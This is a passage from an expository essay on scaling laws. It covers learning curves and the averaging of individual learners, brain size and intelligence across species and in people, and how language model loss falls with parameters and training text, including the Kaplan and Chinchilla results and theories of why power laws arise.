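Each possible width gives a straight line, and the average of these lines is exactly exponential. Shepard showed that many other assumptions about the widths give nearly the same curve. His is a stronger kind of explanation than Hick's because it depends on the problem the learner faces and hardly at all on the learner's nervous system. It predicts that very different creatures generalise in the same way.

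In *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, bees learned the position of a reward, and their generalisation to other positions fell exponentially with changes in both distance from a landmark and direction to it. In *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, people made up names for unfamiliar objects, and the chance that two objects got the same name fell exponentially with their dissimilarity.

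However, the derivation covers only a single example. A learner that sees more examples learns more about the range, and Shepard's theory predicts that the curve will then change shape. The law also assumes that stimuli are points in a continuous space, which suits colours better than family trees. When stimuli are so alike that people confuse them, the curve is often closer to a bell shape.

### Practice and the effect of averaging

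The power law of practice looked at least as secure as these. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom compared curves for 15 experiments, on tasks from simple movements to problem solving. The power law fitted the averaged data better than an exponential did in all 15, as Evans, Brown and colleagues recount in *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018). The two candidates for the response time after N trials were:

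power law: T = α + βN^(−r)

exponential: T = α + βe^(−rN)

In both, α is the best time a person can reach and r is a learning rate. Under the exponential, every trial closes about the same fraction of the remaining gap between a person's time and α, whereas under the power law that fraction is about r/N, so it shrinks with practice. Newell and Rosenbloom explained this shrinking by chunking. In one task, people saw a pattern of lights on a row of ten and pressed the matching buttons. Small patterns recur often, so people soon learn to handle them as single units, but any particular large pattern comes up rarely, so each further gain takes longer.

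In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted power and exponential curves to each person's data separately, in 17 data sets. The exponential fitted better for most people, and the power law had come largely from averaging across people.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each learner's error falls as e^(−rt), where t is the amount of practice, and that learners differ in their rates r, which follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The density of learners with rate r is then e^(−r), and the average error is:

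∫ e^(−rt) · e^(−r) dr = ∫ e^(−r(1 + t)) dr = 1/(1 + t), for r from 0 to infinity

For large t this is practically 1/t, a power law, although no learner in the group follows one.

| Practice (t) | Error of the median learner | Average error | Share of the remaining error due to the slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 34% |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 65% |

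Fast learners soon have no errors left to remove, so later progress depends on the slow ones. Each learner keeps improving at a constant rate, but the group's progress slows. By t = 9, the average error is about fifty times that of the median learner.

The exponent also describes the group rather than any one learner. If the rates have a gamma distribution with mean 1 and shape m, where a larger m means more similar learners, the average error is (1 + t/m)^(−m). The exponent therefore measures how alike the learners are, and as m grows the curve approaches a plain exponential. Selecting trainees with similar rates would change the form of the group's law without changing how anybody learns. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* uses a similar formula, (t + 1)^μ, for an unrelated reason. It adds 1 to t because t^μ can give probabilities above 1 when t is small.

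The same thing happens in practice. In *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both?*, trainees tied surgical knots 69 times in a row with keyhole instruments. A single exponential fitted most of the individual learning curves, but the group curves needed two exponentials, a fast one and a slow one.

In Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort's analysis, the exponential might have fitted better than the power law because it is the more flexible curve, or because many people start slowly, which worsens the power law's fit more. Their reanalysis with Nathan Evans allowed for both possibilities and found that an exponential, usually one with a slow start, fitted best in 15 of the 17 data sets. The plain power law fitted best in none. A power law with a slow start fitted best in the other two, both on mental arithmetic, though one of those results was close to a tie.

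The choice of curve matters most when extrapolating beyond the data. For one person learning a complicated sequence of key presses, the exponential implied a typical time of 1.71 seconds after unlimited practice, while the power law implied 0.11 seconds, which is hardly long enough for a single press.

### Sudden learning under smooth curves

Even the exponential learning curve assumes that each individual improves gradually. In 2004 Randy Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam examined individual records from standard experiments on pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice. Most animals went quite abruptly from hardly responding to responding at nearly their trained level, often in roughly a single step. These steps came at different times for different animals, so averaging the records produced the familiar smooth curve.

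The averages in the table above could also come from learners who make errors on every trial until they grasp the task, and none afterwards. If half have grasped it by t = 1, three quarters by t = 3 and nine tenths by t = 9, the average error is again 1/(1 + t). The group's curve therefore doesn't show whether its members improved gradually or all at once. The psychologist William Estes warned of this in the 1950s, and *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* applies the warning to people who learn to sort things by a rule, since they may discover the rule suddenly but at different times.

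*Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* reports that the group's average response rate reached its maximum at about the point when no more bees were starting to respond. That maximum was close to the proportion of bees that ever responded multiplied by the rate at which those bees kept responding. If 70 percent of the bees responded and did so on 90 percent of later trials, the group curve would level off at 63 percent, which may not be the response rate of any individual bee.

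Other animals' behaviour has changed less abruptly. When Harris fitted curves to individual rats learning to approach a food tray, responding often began late but then rose relatively gradually. A model with exponential growth in learning, and a threshold that learning must reach before the rat responds, fitted each rat as well as the curve that Gallistel and colleagues had recommended. A late start therefore doesn't prove that learning was sudden, because learning may have been building up below the threshold.

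Performance can also lag behind knowledge. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, describe mice that learned to lick for water after one tone but not after another. Early in training, the mice told the tones apart better on occasional trials without water than on ordinary trials, perhaps because they were too eager when water was available. They had learned the rule within a few dozen trials, but their performance on ordinary trials improved much more slowly.

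Some people improve in jumps. Timothy Rickard had people check sums such as F + 9 = O, which can be checked by counting nine letters on from F. In 71 percent of the practice records there was a sharp transition, apparently because people stopped counting and began to remember the answer. In about half of the records, they sometimes went back to counting. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that even the exponential with a slow start fits those records poorly.

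The objection about averaging applies less to Hick's law and the matching law. Hick's first results came from one person, and *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* reports a pilot in which the law held for each of six young adults as well as for the group. Herrnstein plotted each pigeon separately, but every point pools at least five sessions of 60 rewards each. The matching law therefore describes how a bird divides thousands of pecks and is little help in predicting the next one.

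Averages can still be useful to forecast. Someone training a thousand people could use 1/(1 + t) to predict how many would still be making mistakes at t = 9, if new trainees had the same mix of learning rates as earlier ones. The formula would not predict when any particular trainee would improve. A language model's prediction error is also an average over many kinds of text, so it can fall smoothly even if some of the model's abilities appear suddenly.

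## Does intelligence across species rise with brain size?

Learning curves show how a given brain improves with practice, but not how much a larger brain would improve with the same practice. Mammalian brains range from 0.04 grams in the Etruscan shrew to 10 kilograms in the sperm whale, and *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus* notes that cognitive abilities do not vary as much. Among monkeys and apes, though, species with larger brains tend to perform better on tests. Researchers disagree about which measure of the brain matters and whether the pattern extends to other animals.

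### How brains grow with bodies

Bigger animals have bigger brains, but brain size increases more slowly than body size. For about a century biologists described the relation as a power law. Theorists favoured an exponent of either 0.67, which relates an animal's surface area to its volume, or 0.75, which they derived from the brain's energy needs. An animal 1,000 times as heavy as another would have a brain about 100 times as heavy under the first exponent and about 180 times as heavy under the second.

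Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, found that brain mass plotted against body mass for 1,504 mammal species follows a curve on logarithmic axes, rather than the straight line of a power law. The same percentage increase in body mass brings a 44 percent smaller increase in brain mass among the largest mammals than among the smallest. Earlier researchers had found different exponents for different groups of mammals and proposed a special explanation for each. They had probably fitted straight lines to different parts of one curve.

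*Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) extends the same team's curve to 4,679 species, including birds, fish and insects. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 7.8 kilograms; the straight line predicts about 12 and the curve about 7. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* argues instead that there is no single curve, because the relation shifted several times as primates evolved. On either view, the straight line looked adequate for a century but was badly wrong for the largest animals.

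### Absolute or relative size

A large body may need a large brain just to run it, so researchers often correct for body size. The best-known correction is the encephalisation quotient (EQ), which Harry Jerison popularised in the 1970s. It divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for a typical mammal of its size:

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)), with both masses in grams

A 65-kilogram person with a 1,350-gram brain has an EQ of about 7, and a five-tonne elephant with a 4.6-kilogram brain has an EQ of 1.3. This ranking seems sensible, but EQ also ranks capuchin monkeys above gorillas. A 3-kilogram capuchin with a 70-gram brain has an EQ of 2.8, while a 120-kilogram gorilla with a 500-gram brain has an EQ of only 1.7.

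In *Do some taxa have better domain general cognition than others*, Deaner et al. (2006) combined published results from nine kinds of test on primates, such as reaching food by a detour or learning that a reward has moved. Some genera did better overall, with the great apes, including the gorilla, scoring highest, but no genus did especially well on particular kinds of test. In 2007 Deaner, Isler, Burkart and van Schaik compared how well eight measures of brain size predicted these overall scores. The sizes of the whole brain and of the neocortex, its folded outer layer, both predicted the scores well, but the measures that corrected for body size did not.

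Deaner allowed that body size may still matter. In *Bigger Is Smarter!*, Grand Valley State University's summary of the study, he points out that men generally have larger brains than women but no consistent advantage in IQ, and that elephants and whales have larger brains than people. *A farewell to EQ* uses differences between the sexes to estimate a smaller correction for body size than EQ makes. If males and females of a species are equally intelligent, the larger sex must need its extra brain for its larger body. Among primates whose sexes differ greatly in size, this gives an exponent of about 0.27, so an animal 1,000 times as heavy would need a brain only about 6.5 times as large to be equally intelligent. Brain size corrected this way fits the results of cognitive tests better than EQ does.

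The answer may also differ between groups of animals. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites a comparison of 39 carnivore species in which relative brain size predicted success at solving a problem.

Shared ancestry makes all these comparisons weaker evidence than the number of species suggests. Gorillas, chimpanzees and orangutans have large brains and do well on tests, but they probably inherited both traits from a common ancestor, so they are closer to one observation than to three. They also inherited long childhoods and skilful hands from that ancestor, and these would predict the scores too. Statistical methods can allow for relatedness but cannot separate the effects of traits that always changed together.

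A breeding experiment with guppies gives good evidence that brain size can affect learning, though only for one species and one kind of task. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies, and reported in 2013 that large-brained females did better at a task that required telling numbers apart. *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* cites later work showing that females from the large-brained lines also had more neurons.

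### Self-control in 36 species

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues gave the same two tests to 567 animals from 36 species. In one, an animal learned to find food under one cup, then watched the experimenter move the food to another. It failed if it still searched under the first cup. In the other, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, then got a transparent one. It failed if it reached straight for the visible food and hit the side. Absolute brain volume best predicted a species' score, while the size of its social groups predicted little.

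Later work has narrowed this result. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reports that only monkeys and apes did better than chance on the cup test, and that the correlation with brain size was absent in other mammals. However, the analysis included only three bird species.

More birds have since taken the cylinder test, and *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* found that these three species did about as well as great apes. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, points out that brain size did predict performance among the birds in that study, even though they matched primates with far larger brains. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, tested great tits, whose brains have a thousandth of the volume of a chimpanzee's. The great tits succeeded on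 80 percent of trials, almost as often as crows and apes.

These results could mean that brain size matters little, or that the cylinder is a poor test of intelligence. Parrots are among the best animals at giving up a small reward now for a bigger one later. The cylinder tests a much simpler skill, holding back a useless movement, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* asks whether parrots' poor performance on it is due to the birds or the task. Motivation can also distort results. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, describe small monkeys among which females solved problems better than males, but not after researchers accounted for how attentive the males were to the test.

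### Counting neurons

Brains of the same mass can contain very different numbers of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count them by dissolving brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in a sample. She and her colleagues found that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy, because its neurons are also larger. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only about 11 times as heavy. A rodent with a brain as heavy as a person's would therefore have about 12 billion neurons, compared with a person's 86 billion.

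The counts in the table come from Herculano-Houzel's group and, for the birds, from Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues. The last column covers the cerebral cortex or, in birds, the pallium, which has a similar function.

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
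| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

Almost 98 percent of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps control movement. Counting cortical neurons therefore puts people above elephants, and it makes the abilities of crows and parrots less surprising. It does not explain the great tit's result, because even with ten times as many neurons per gram as a chimpanzee, a great tit would have about 1 percent as many in total.

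Whales are a more serious problem for the idea that intelligence follows cortical neuron count. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. Their counting method differed from Herculano-Houzel's, and she expects the true figure to be far lower. If the estimate is right, neuron counts alone don't rank species in the order most people expect, though nobody has given pilot whales the cognitive tests used on primates.

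Neuron counts are also hard to separate from simpler measures such as brain and body size. According to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, body size accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals and about 90 percent among primates. So among primates, a test score that rises with neuron count will almost inevitably rise with brain and body mass too. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* disputes the more basic idea that the brain is a general computer whose power depends on its volume or number of neurons.

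### General factors in animals

If brain size raises general ability, we might expect individual animals to show a general factor, as people do. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including running a maze, telling odours apart and a test of learned fear. A single component accounted for 38 percent of the variance in the mice's performance. Burkart and colleagues put the usual figure for rodents at 30 to 40 percent, which they call similar to the human figure.

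But the number of tests affects this percentage. Even if five tests were completely unrelated, the first component would account for at least 20 percent of the variance, and chance correlations in a sample of 56 would raise that to nearly 30 percent. With five tests, a share of 38 percent corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.22, half the human figure. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, avoided this problem by averaging the correlations instead. The mean of 555 correlations was 0.185 (95 percent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they consider relatively weak support for general intelligence.

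Unreliable tests may explain part of the difference. If half the variance in each animal test is measurement error, a true correlation of 0.37 would appear as 0.185. There is also some evidence that the mouse factor is not a statistical accident. In the studies Burkart and colleagues review, the factor predicted how well mice did on separate reasoning tasks, neither fear nor physical fitness explained it, and training the mice's working memory raised their scores on it.

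The evidence from apes is less consistent. One team found no single factor in 106 chimpanzees, but another found a heritable one in 99 chimpanzees that took most of the same tests. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reply to Burkart and colleagues that a general factor is a statistical abstraction and cannot show how the underlying processes work or evolved. This is true of general factors in both people and mice, but the training experiments begin to test a mechanism.

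### Brain size and IQ in people

Among people, the correlation between brain volume and IQ is positive but small. In 2022 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined results from more than 26,000 people and estimated it at 0.24, and most reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values in the mid-0.20s. In 2017 Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates found a higher correlation, 0.39, in studies with the best intelligence tests. James Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 within pairs of siblings in 2019, so differences between families don't fully explain the link.

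A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variance in IQ. The standard deviation of brain volume is roughly 10 percent of the average, so someone with a brain 10 percent larger than average has an expected IQ of about 104. Someone with an IQ of 145, three standard deviations above average, has an expected brain volume about 7 percent above average.

This seems hard to reconcile with machine learning, where returns to scale diminish sharply. If error falls as the −0.07 power of model size, a 10 percent larger model has about 0.7 percent less error. Yet people whose brains differ in size by a few percent range from those who struggle with fractions to those who discover new mathematics.

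Part of the puzzle comes from how IQ tests work. Test designers leave out questions that everybody or nobody can answer, because these don't distinguish between people, and then define 15 points as one standard deviation, however small the real difference is. The spread looks modest on a test with natural units, such as the number of digits a person can repeat after hearing them once, which is between five and nine for most adults. But the choice of questions on an IQ test can't explain why some people make discoveries that are beyond nearly everyone else.

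Small differences in ability could also produce large differences in results. Someone who gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete a 100-step problem without error 13 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, the chance is 37 percent. The physicist William Shockley argued in 1957 that scientific output depends on many factors multiplied together, so a researcher who is 50 percent better at each of eight factors would publish about 25 times as much. Interest adds to the effect, since a child who enjoys mathematics practises it more. If these explanations are right, gaps between people should widen as tasks get longer. They account for differences in discoveries better than for differences on short test questions.

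The simplest explanation is that people differ mainly in things other than scale. Engineers who measure a scaling law keep the design and training method as constant as they can, whereas no two people have the same wiring, chemistry or upbringing. Brain volume explains only 6 percent of the variance in IQ. Geneticists have found that many genetic variants each affect intelligence slightly, and that rare damaging mutations tend to lower it. Some of these variants may make neurons noisier or slower to adapt, though nobody has shown that they do. That would resemble a badly tuned training run more than a small model. A few large differences in brain design are a less likely cause, because they would tend to sort people into distinct groups, and IQ scores follow a smooth bell curve.

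If this is right, the two sets of data are consistent. It would also mean that we can't use the range of human ability to estimate how much more computation an AI model would need to go from average to exceptional human performance.

### Did people get smarter by scaling up a primate brain?

Herculano-Houzel describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, because it has about as many neurons as her scaling rule for primates predicts for a brain of its mass. Supporters of scaling in AI, such as Gwern, cite her work as evidence that more of the same can produce new abilities. A human brain is over three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's, and anatomists have found no radically new part in it.

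The evolutionary record supports some of this argument. Venditti and colleagues found that brain mass rose along more than 80 percent of the branches of the primate family tree, while body mass rose along fewer than 65 percent. On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size evolved 23 times as fast as the background rate for mammals. A human brain makes up 2 to 3 percent of the body's mass but uses up to 20 percent of its resting energy, so larger brains must have brought some benefit that outweighed the extra energy use. Venditti and colleagues suggest that this benefit may have involved social life or the visual control of grasping hands, among other possibilities, so it need not have been general intelligence.

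Other things changed along with size. Bigger brains take longer to mature, as Burkart and colleagues note, so a species with more neurons also has more years to learn. In machine learning terms, model size and training data increased together. A matching neuron count also doesn't rule out changes in wiring, including any that made language possible. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human relative from Indonesia, had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, and archaeologists have found stone tools alongside its remains.

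Culture is the largest confound. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-year-old children. The children had brains more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, but did no better than the chimpanzees on tests of space, quantity and cause. They did far better on social tests, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. Harder tests of physical reasoning might have separated such young children from the apes, but an advantage in learning from others would let each generation build on what the last one knew. Human brains had reached roughly their present size by about 300,000 years ago, long before farming, writing or science, so most of what people have learned to do since then came without any further increase in brain size.

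## How does a language model's prediction error fall as training grows?

Scaling is easier to study in language models than in brains, because engineers can train hundreds of versions that differ only in size or the amount of training text. The pretraining loss falls so smoothly as training grows that companies use curves fitted to small training runs to plan large ones.

### What the loss measures

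A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that does come next. Suppose a model reads "The dog chased the cat", and each word is one token.

| Next word | dog | chased | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
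| Probability the model gave it | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Loss | 3.91 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

The average loss is 2.25, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^2.25, or about 9.5, equally likely words each time. A better model that gave "cat" a probability of 0.50 would have an average loss of 2.07.

No model can reach zero loss on ordinary text. After "The coin came up", the best possible prediction gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, for a loss of 0.69. The average unavoidable loss is the entropy of the text, and nobody knows its exact value.

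Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss on a large body of text. Each token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter to predict and another four to learn from. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. If the number of operations is fixed, a bigger model has to train on less text.

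### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the best size for a model

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss fell as the −0.076 power of the number of parameters when text and training time were plentiful, and as the −0.095 power of the number of tokens when the model was large enough. The exponent for computation was between −0.05 and −0.06, depending on how the researchers counted computation. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

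These exponents are small. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by 5 percent, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that halving the loss would take about 10,000 times as many parameters. The law was influential because it held over so many orders of magnitude that researchers could use small models to predict the loss of much larger ones.

Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that most of any increase in computation should go into bigger models. By their estimate, the best model size grew as the 0.73 power of computation, and the amount of text only as the 0.27 power. With ten times the computation, a company would train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Companies did build very large models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion. Each learned from about 300 billion tokens, less than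 two per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) concluded instead, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that parameters and training tokens should grow about equally fast as computation increases. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one analysis they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. A model that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large sees too little text before the budget runs out, so the loss is lowest at a size in between. That size grew as the 0.49 power of computation. Two other methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46, and all three are close to the 0.5 that equal growth implies.

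To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much computation as Gopher. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of a varied collection. This was a long extrapolation, since Chinchilla used nearly 200 times the largest of the nine amounts of computation they had used to find the valleys. The test was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a better method for adjusting its parameters. But in a smaller comparison, they trained models of 2.8 and 4.7 billion parameters with the same method, and the smaller model, which their analysis recommended, again did better.

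They suspected that the learning rate explained the disagreement with Kaplan. The learning rate is the size of the adjustments to the parameters, and engineers usually reduce it over the course of a run. A model measured halfway through a long run has not yet benefited from the small final adjustments, so training on less text looks worse than it is.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters when they counted a model's parameters. These form a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and the table is a small part of a large model but most of a tiny one. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), a model with 5.2 million parameters has only 0.33 million by Kaplan's count, while one with 902 million has 826 million. The larger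 model is therefore 174 times the size of the smaller one, but 2,500 times by Kaplan's count, so the best model size seems to grow much faster than it does. When Pearce and Song trained five very small models, the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule moved it only from 0.46 to 0.49.

### A formula for the loss

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the loss itself:

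L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second term is the extra loss because the model is finite, and the third is the extra loss because the text is. Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion, the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

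If computation grows tenfold, split evenly so that parameters and tokens each grow by √10, or 3.16, the second term shrinks to 0.056 and the third to 0.118, for a loss of 1.86. Another tenfold increase lowers the loss to 1.81, and a third increase lowers it to 1.78. The three increases reduce the loss by 0.072, 0.051 and 0.036. These reductions shrink because each tenfold increase removes about 29 percent of the remaining loss above E.

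These constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, lacked the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The published formula fitted these runs badly. It also implied that a model like Chinchilla should have about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods gave about 20, close to the ratio Chinchilla used. Its margins of error were so narrow that Hoffmann and colleagues would have needed some 600,000 training runs to justify them. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the program that fitted the formula had stopped too early. Rounding b to two decimal places had made the fit worse.

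The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. They restore the advice of 20 tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that this advice holds up well. But the corrections considerably change the formula's predictions for larger budgets.

| Computation | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
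|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 1.86 |

At Chinchilla's scale, the two versions' predicted losses differ by only 2 percent. But reaching a loss of 1.86 would take ten times Chinchilla's computation with the original constants and 1,000 times with the corrected ones. Most of this difference comes from the floor, E, and the corrected estimate of E still has a standard error of 0.03. The data determine the loss of models close to those already trained much more precisely than they determine the floor.

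Kaplan's formulas set no minimum for the loss, so they had to fail eventually. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at about 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten, where the loss predicted from computation would fall below what the available text allowed. They guessed that the loss at that point, about 1.7, might be the entropy of language. This is close to Hoffmann's original E, but the two groups used different text and different tokens, so the agreement means little.

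Leaving out the floor also changes the exponents. Kaplan's exponent for computation is 0.057, while the Chinchilla data give 0.178 once E is subtracted. Pearce and Song compare the two and show that they describe roughly the same curve over the range of Kaplan's small models, so an exponent means little without its formula.

### Why would the loss follow a power law?

Kaplan and colleagues had no explanation for their scaling laws, and wrote that this made it hard to know when to trust them. Researchers have since proposed several explanations.

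Sharma and Kaplan (2020) argued in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that the exponent depends on how many ways the data can vary. A photograph of a face has thousands of pixels, but most of the differences between photographs come from angle, lighting, expression and a limited number of other things. Suppose that d such quantities determine what a model has to predict. The model divides this d-dimensional space into cells, roughly one per parameter, and approximates the right answer in each cell with a flat surface. Halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many parameters. The gap between a smooth curve and its flat approximation shrinks with the square of the cell's width, so it falls by a factor of 4. The loss above the floor shrinks with the square of the gap, so it falls by a factor of 16. That loss is therefore proportional to N^(−4/d), where N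 is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters halves it if d is 4, but lowers it by only 5 percent if d is 53.

The theory did well on artificial data, for which Sharma and Kaplan could choose the dimension d. For language, Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but they measured a dimension of at least 90 inside language models. They note that the theory sets only a minimum for the exponent, because the loss can fall faster if the data have a simple structure. The corrected Chinchilla exponent widens the gap, since it implies a dimension of only about 11 (4/0.348).

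*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory and found some support for it in image recognition. Changing the images changed the exponent, but merging the categories the network had to tell apart did not. On standard image datasets, however, the paper describes the relation between exponent and dimension as "less clear".

Another explanation starts from the averaging that can turn individual exponential learning curves into a group power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a model learns many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, starting with those it needs most often. If it needs the k-th skill with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), the avoidable loss remaining after n skills is proportional to n^−α, so the loss follows a smooth curve even though the model gains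 each skill suddenly. For example, if α is 1, a model with the first 10 skills still lacks the one it needs about 6 percent of the time, and a model with the first 100 lacks it about 0.6 percent of the time.

Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial puzzles of varying frequency. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, but the average loss followed a power law. In the Pythia family of open language models, however, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many skills, which may be right but makes the theory harder to refute.

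The theory also predicts the exponent for data. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, and a model needs to see each skill a certain number of times to learn it, that exponent should be α/(α + 1), where α is the exponent for parameters. With Hoffmann's original α of 0.34, the theory predicts 0.25, which roughly agrees with the original estimate of 0.28. With the corrected α of 0.348, it predicts 0.26, but the corrected estimate is 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. So the theory is probably wrong about data, at least in its simplest form.

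A third possible cause is language itself. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text after seeing up to 100 preceding letters. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted these results and proposed that the new information per letter keeps falling as a power of the length of the preceding text. He also assumed that it approaches zero, which most researchers doubt. *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) calls the evidence from Shannon's experiment meagre, but studies of much larger collections of text have found a similar pattern.

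Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, proves that, under certain broad assumptions, a scaling law follows from word frequencies. By Zipf's law, the k-th most common word appears roughly 1/k times as often as the most common one. Rare words are so numerous that new ones keep appearing however much one has read, so there is always more to learn. However, the predicted exponents don't match the measured ones. Dębowski notes that, in a simple model of this kind, figures from real text imply exponents of 0.2 for tokens and 0.25 for parameters. These are higher than Kaplan's 0.095 and 0.076 but lower than the corrected Chinchilla exponents.

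Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted how loss falls with the amount of training text without using any adjustable constants. Words far apart in a text are only weakly related, and a model can't detect a weak relation until it has seen enough text to distinguish it from chance. The random error in measuring a relation from P tokens falls as 1/√P, so if the relation's strength falls as n^−β with the distance n, the model can use context up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). If the loss above the floor falls as n^−γ with the length of usable context, then it falls as P^(−γ/(2β)) with the amount of text. For example, with β = 1 and γ = 0.3, a hundred times as much text lets the model use ten times as much context, which halves the loss above the floor.

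The prediction closely matched the measured curves for two kinds of transformer on two datasets, one of simple stories and one of Wikipedia articles. This is the best test so far of any theory of how loss depends on data. But the models and datasets were small by current standards, and the researchers had to estimate γ from trained models because they could not count every possible context. The prediction also applies only when the amount of text is the limiting factor.

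Patterns in language can't fully explain why loss falls as a power law, because it also does so without them. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers to predict a random walk on a network of about 8,000 points whose structure contained no power laws. The loss still fell as a power law in both parameters and data, and an exponential fitted less well. Part of the reason may be statistical, since even a program that estimates probabilities by counting has an excess loss that falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data. In the paper's experiments on progressively simpler imitations of English, the exponent for parameters changed steadily while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

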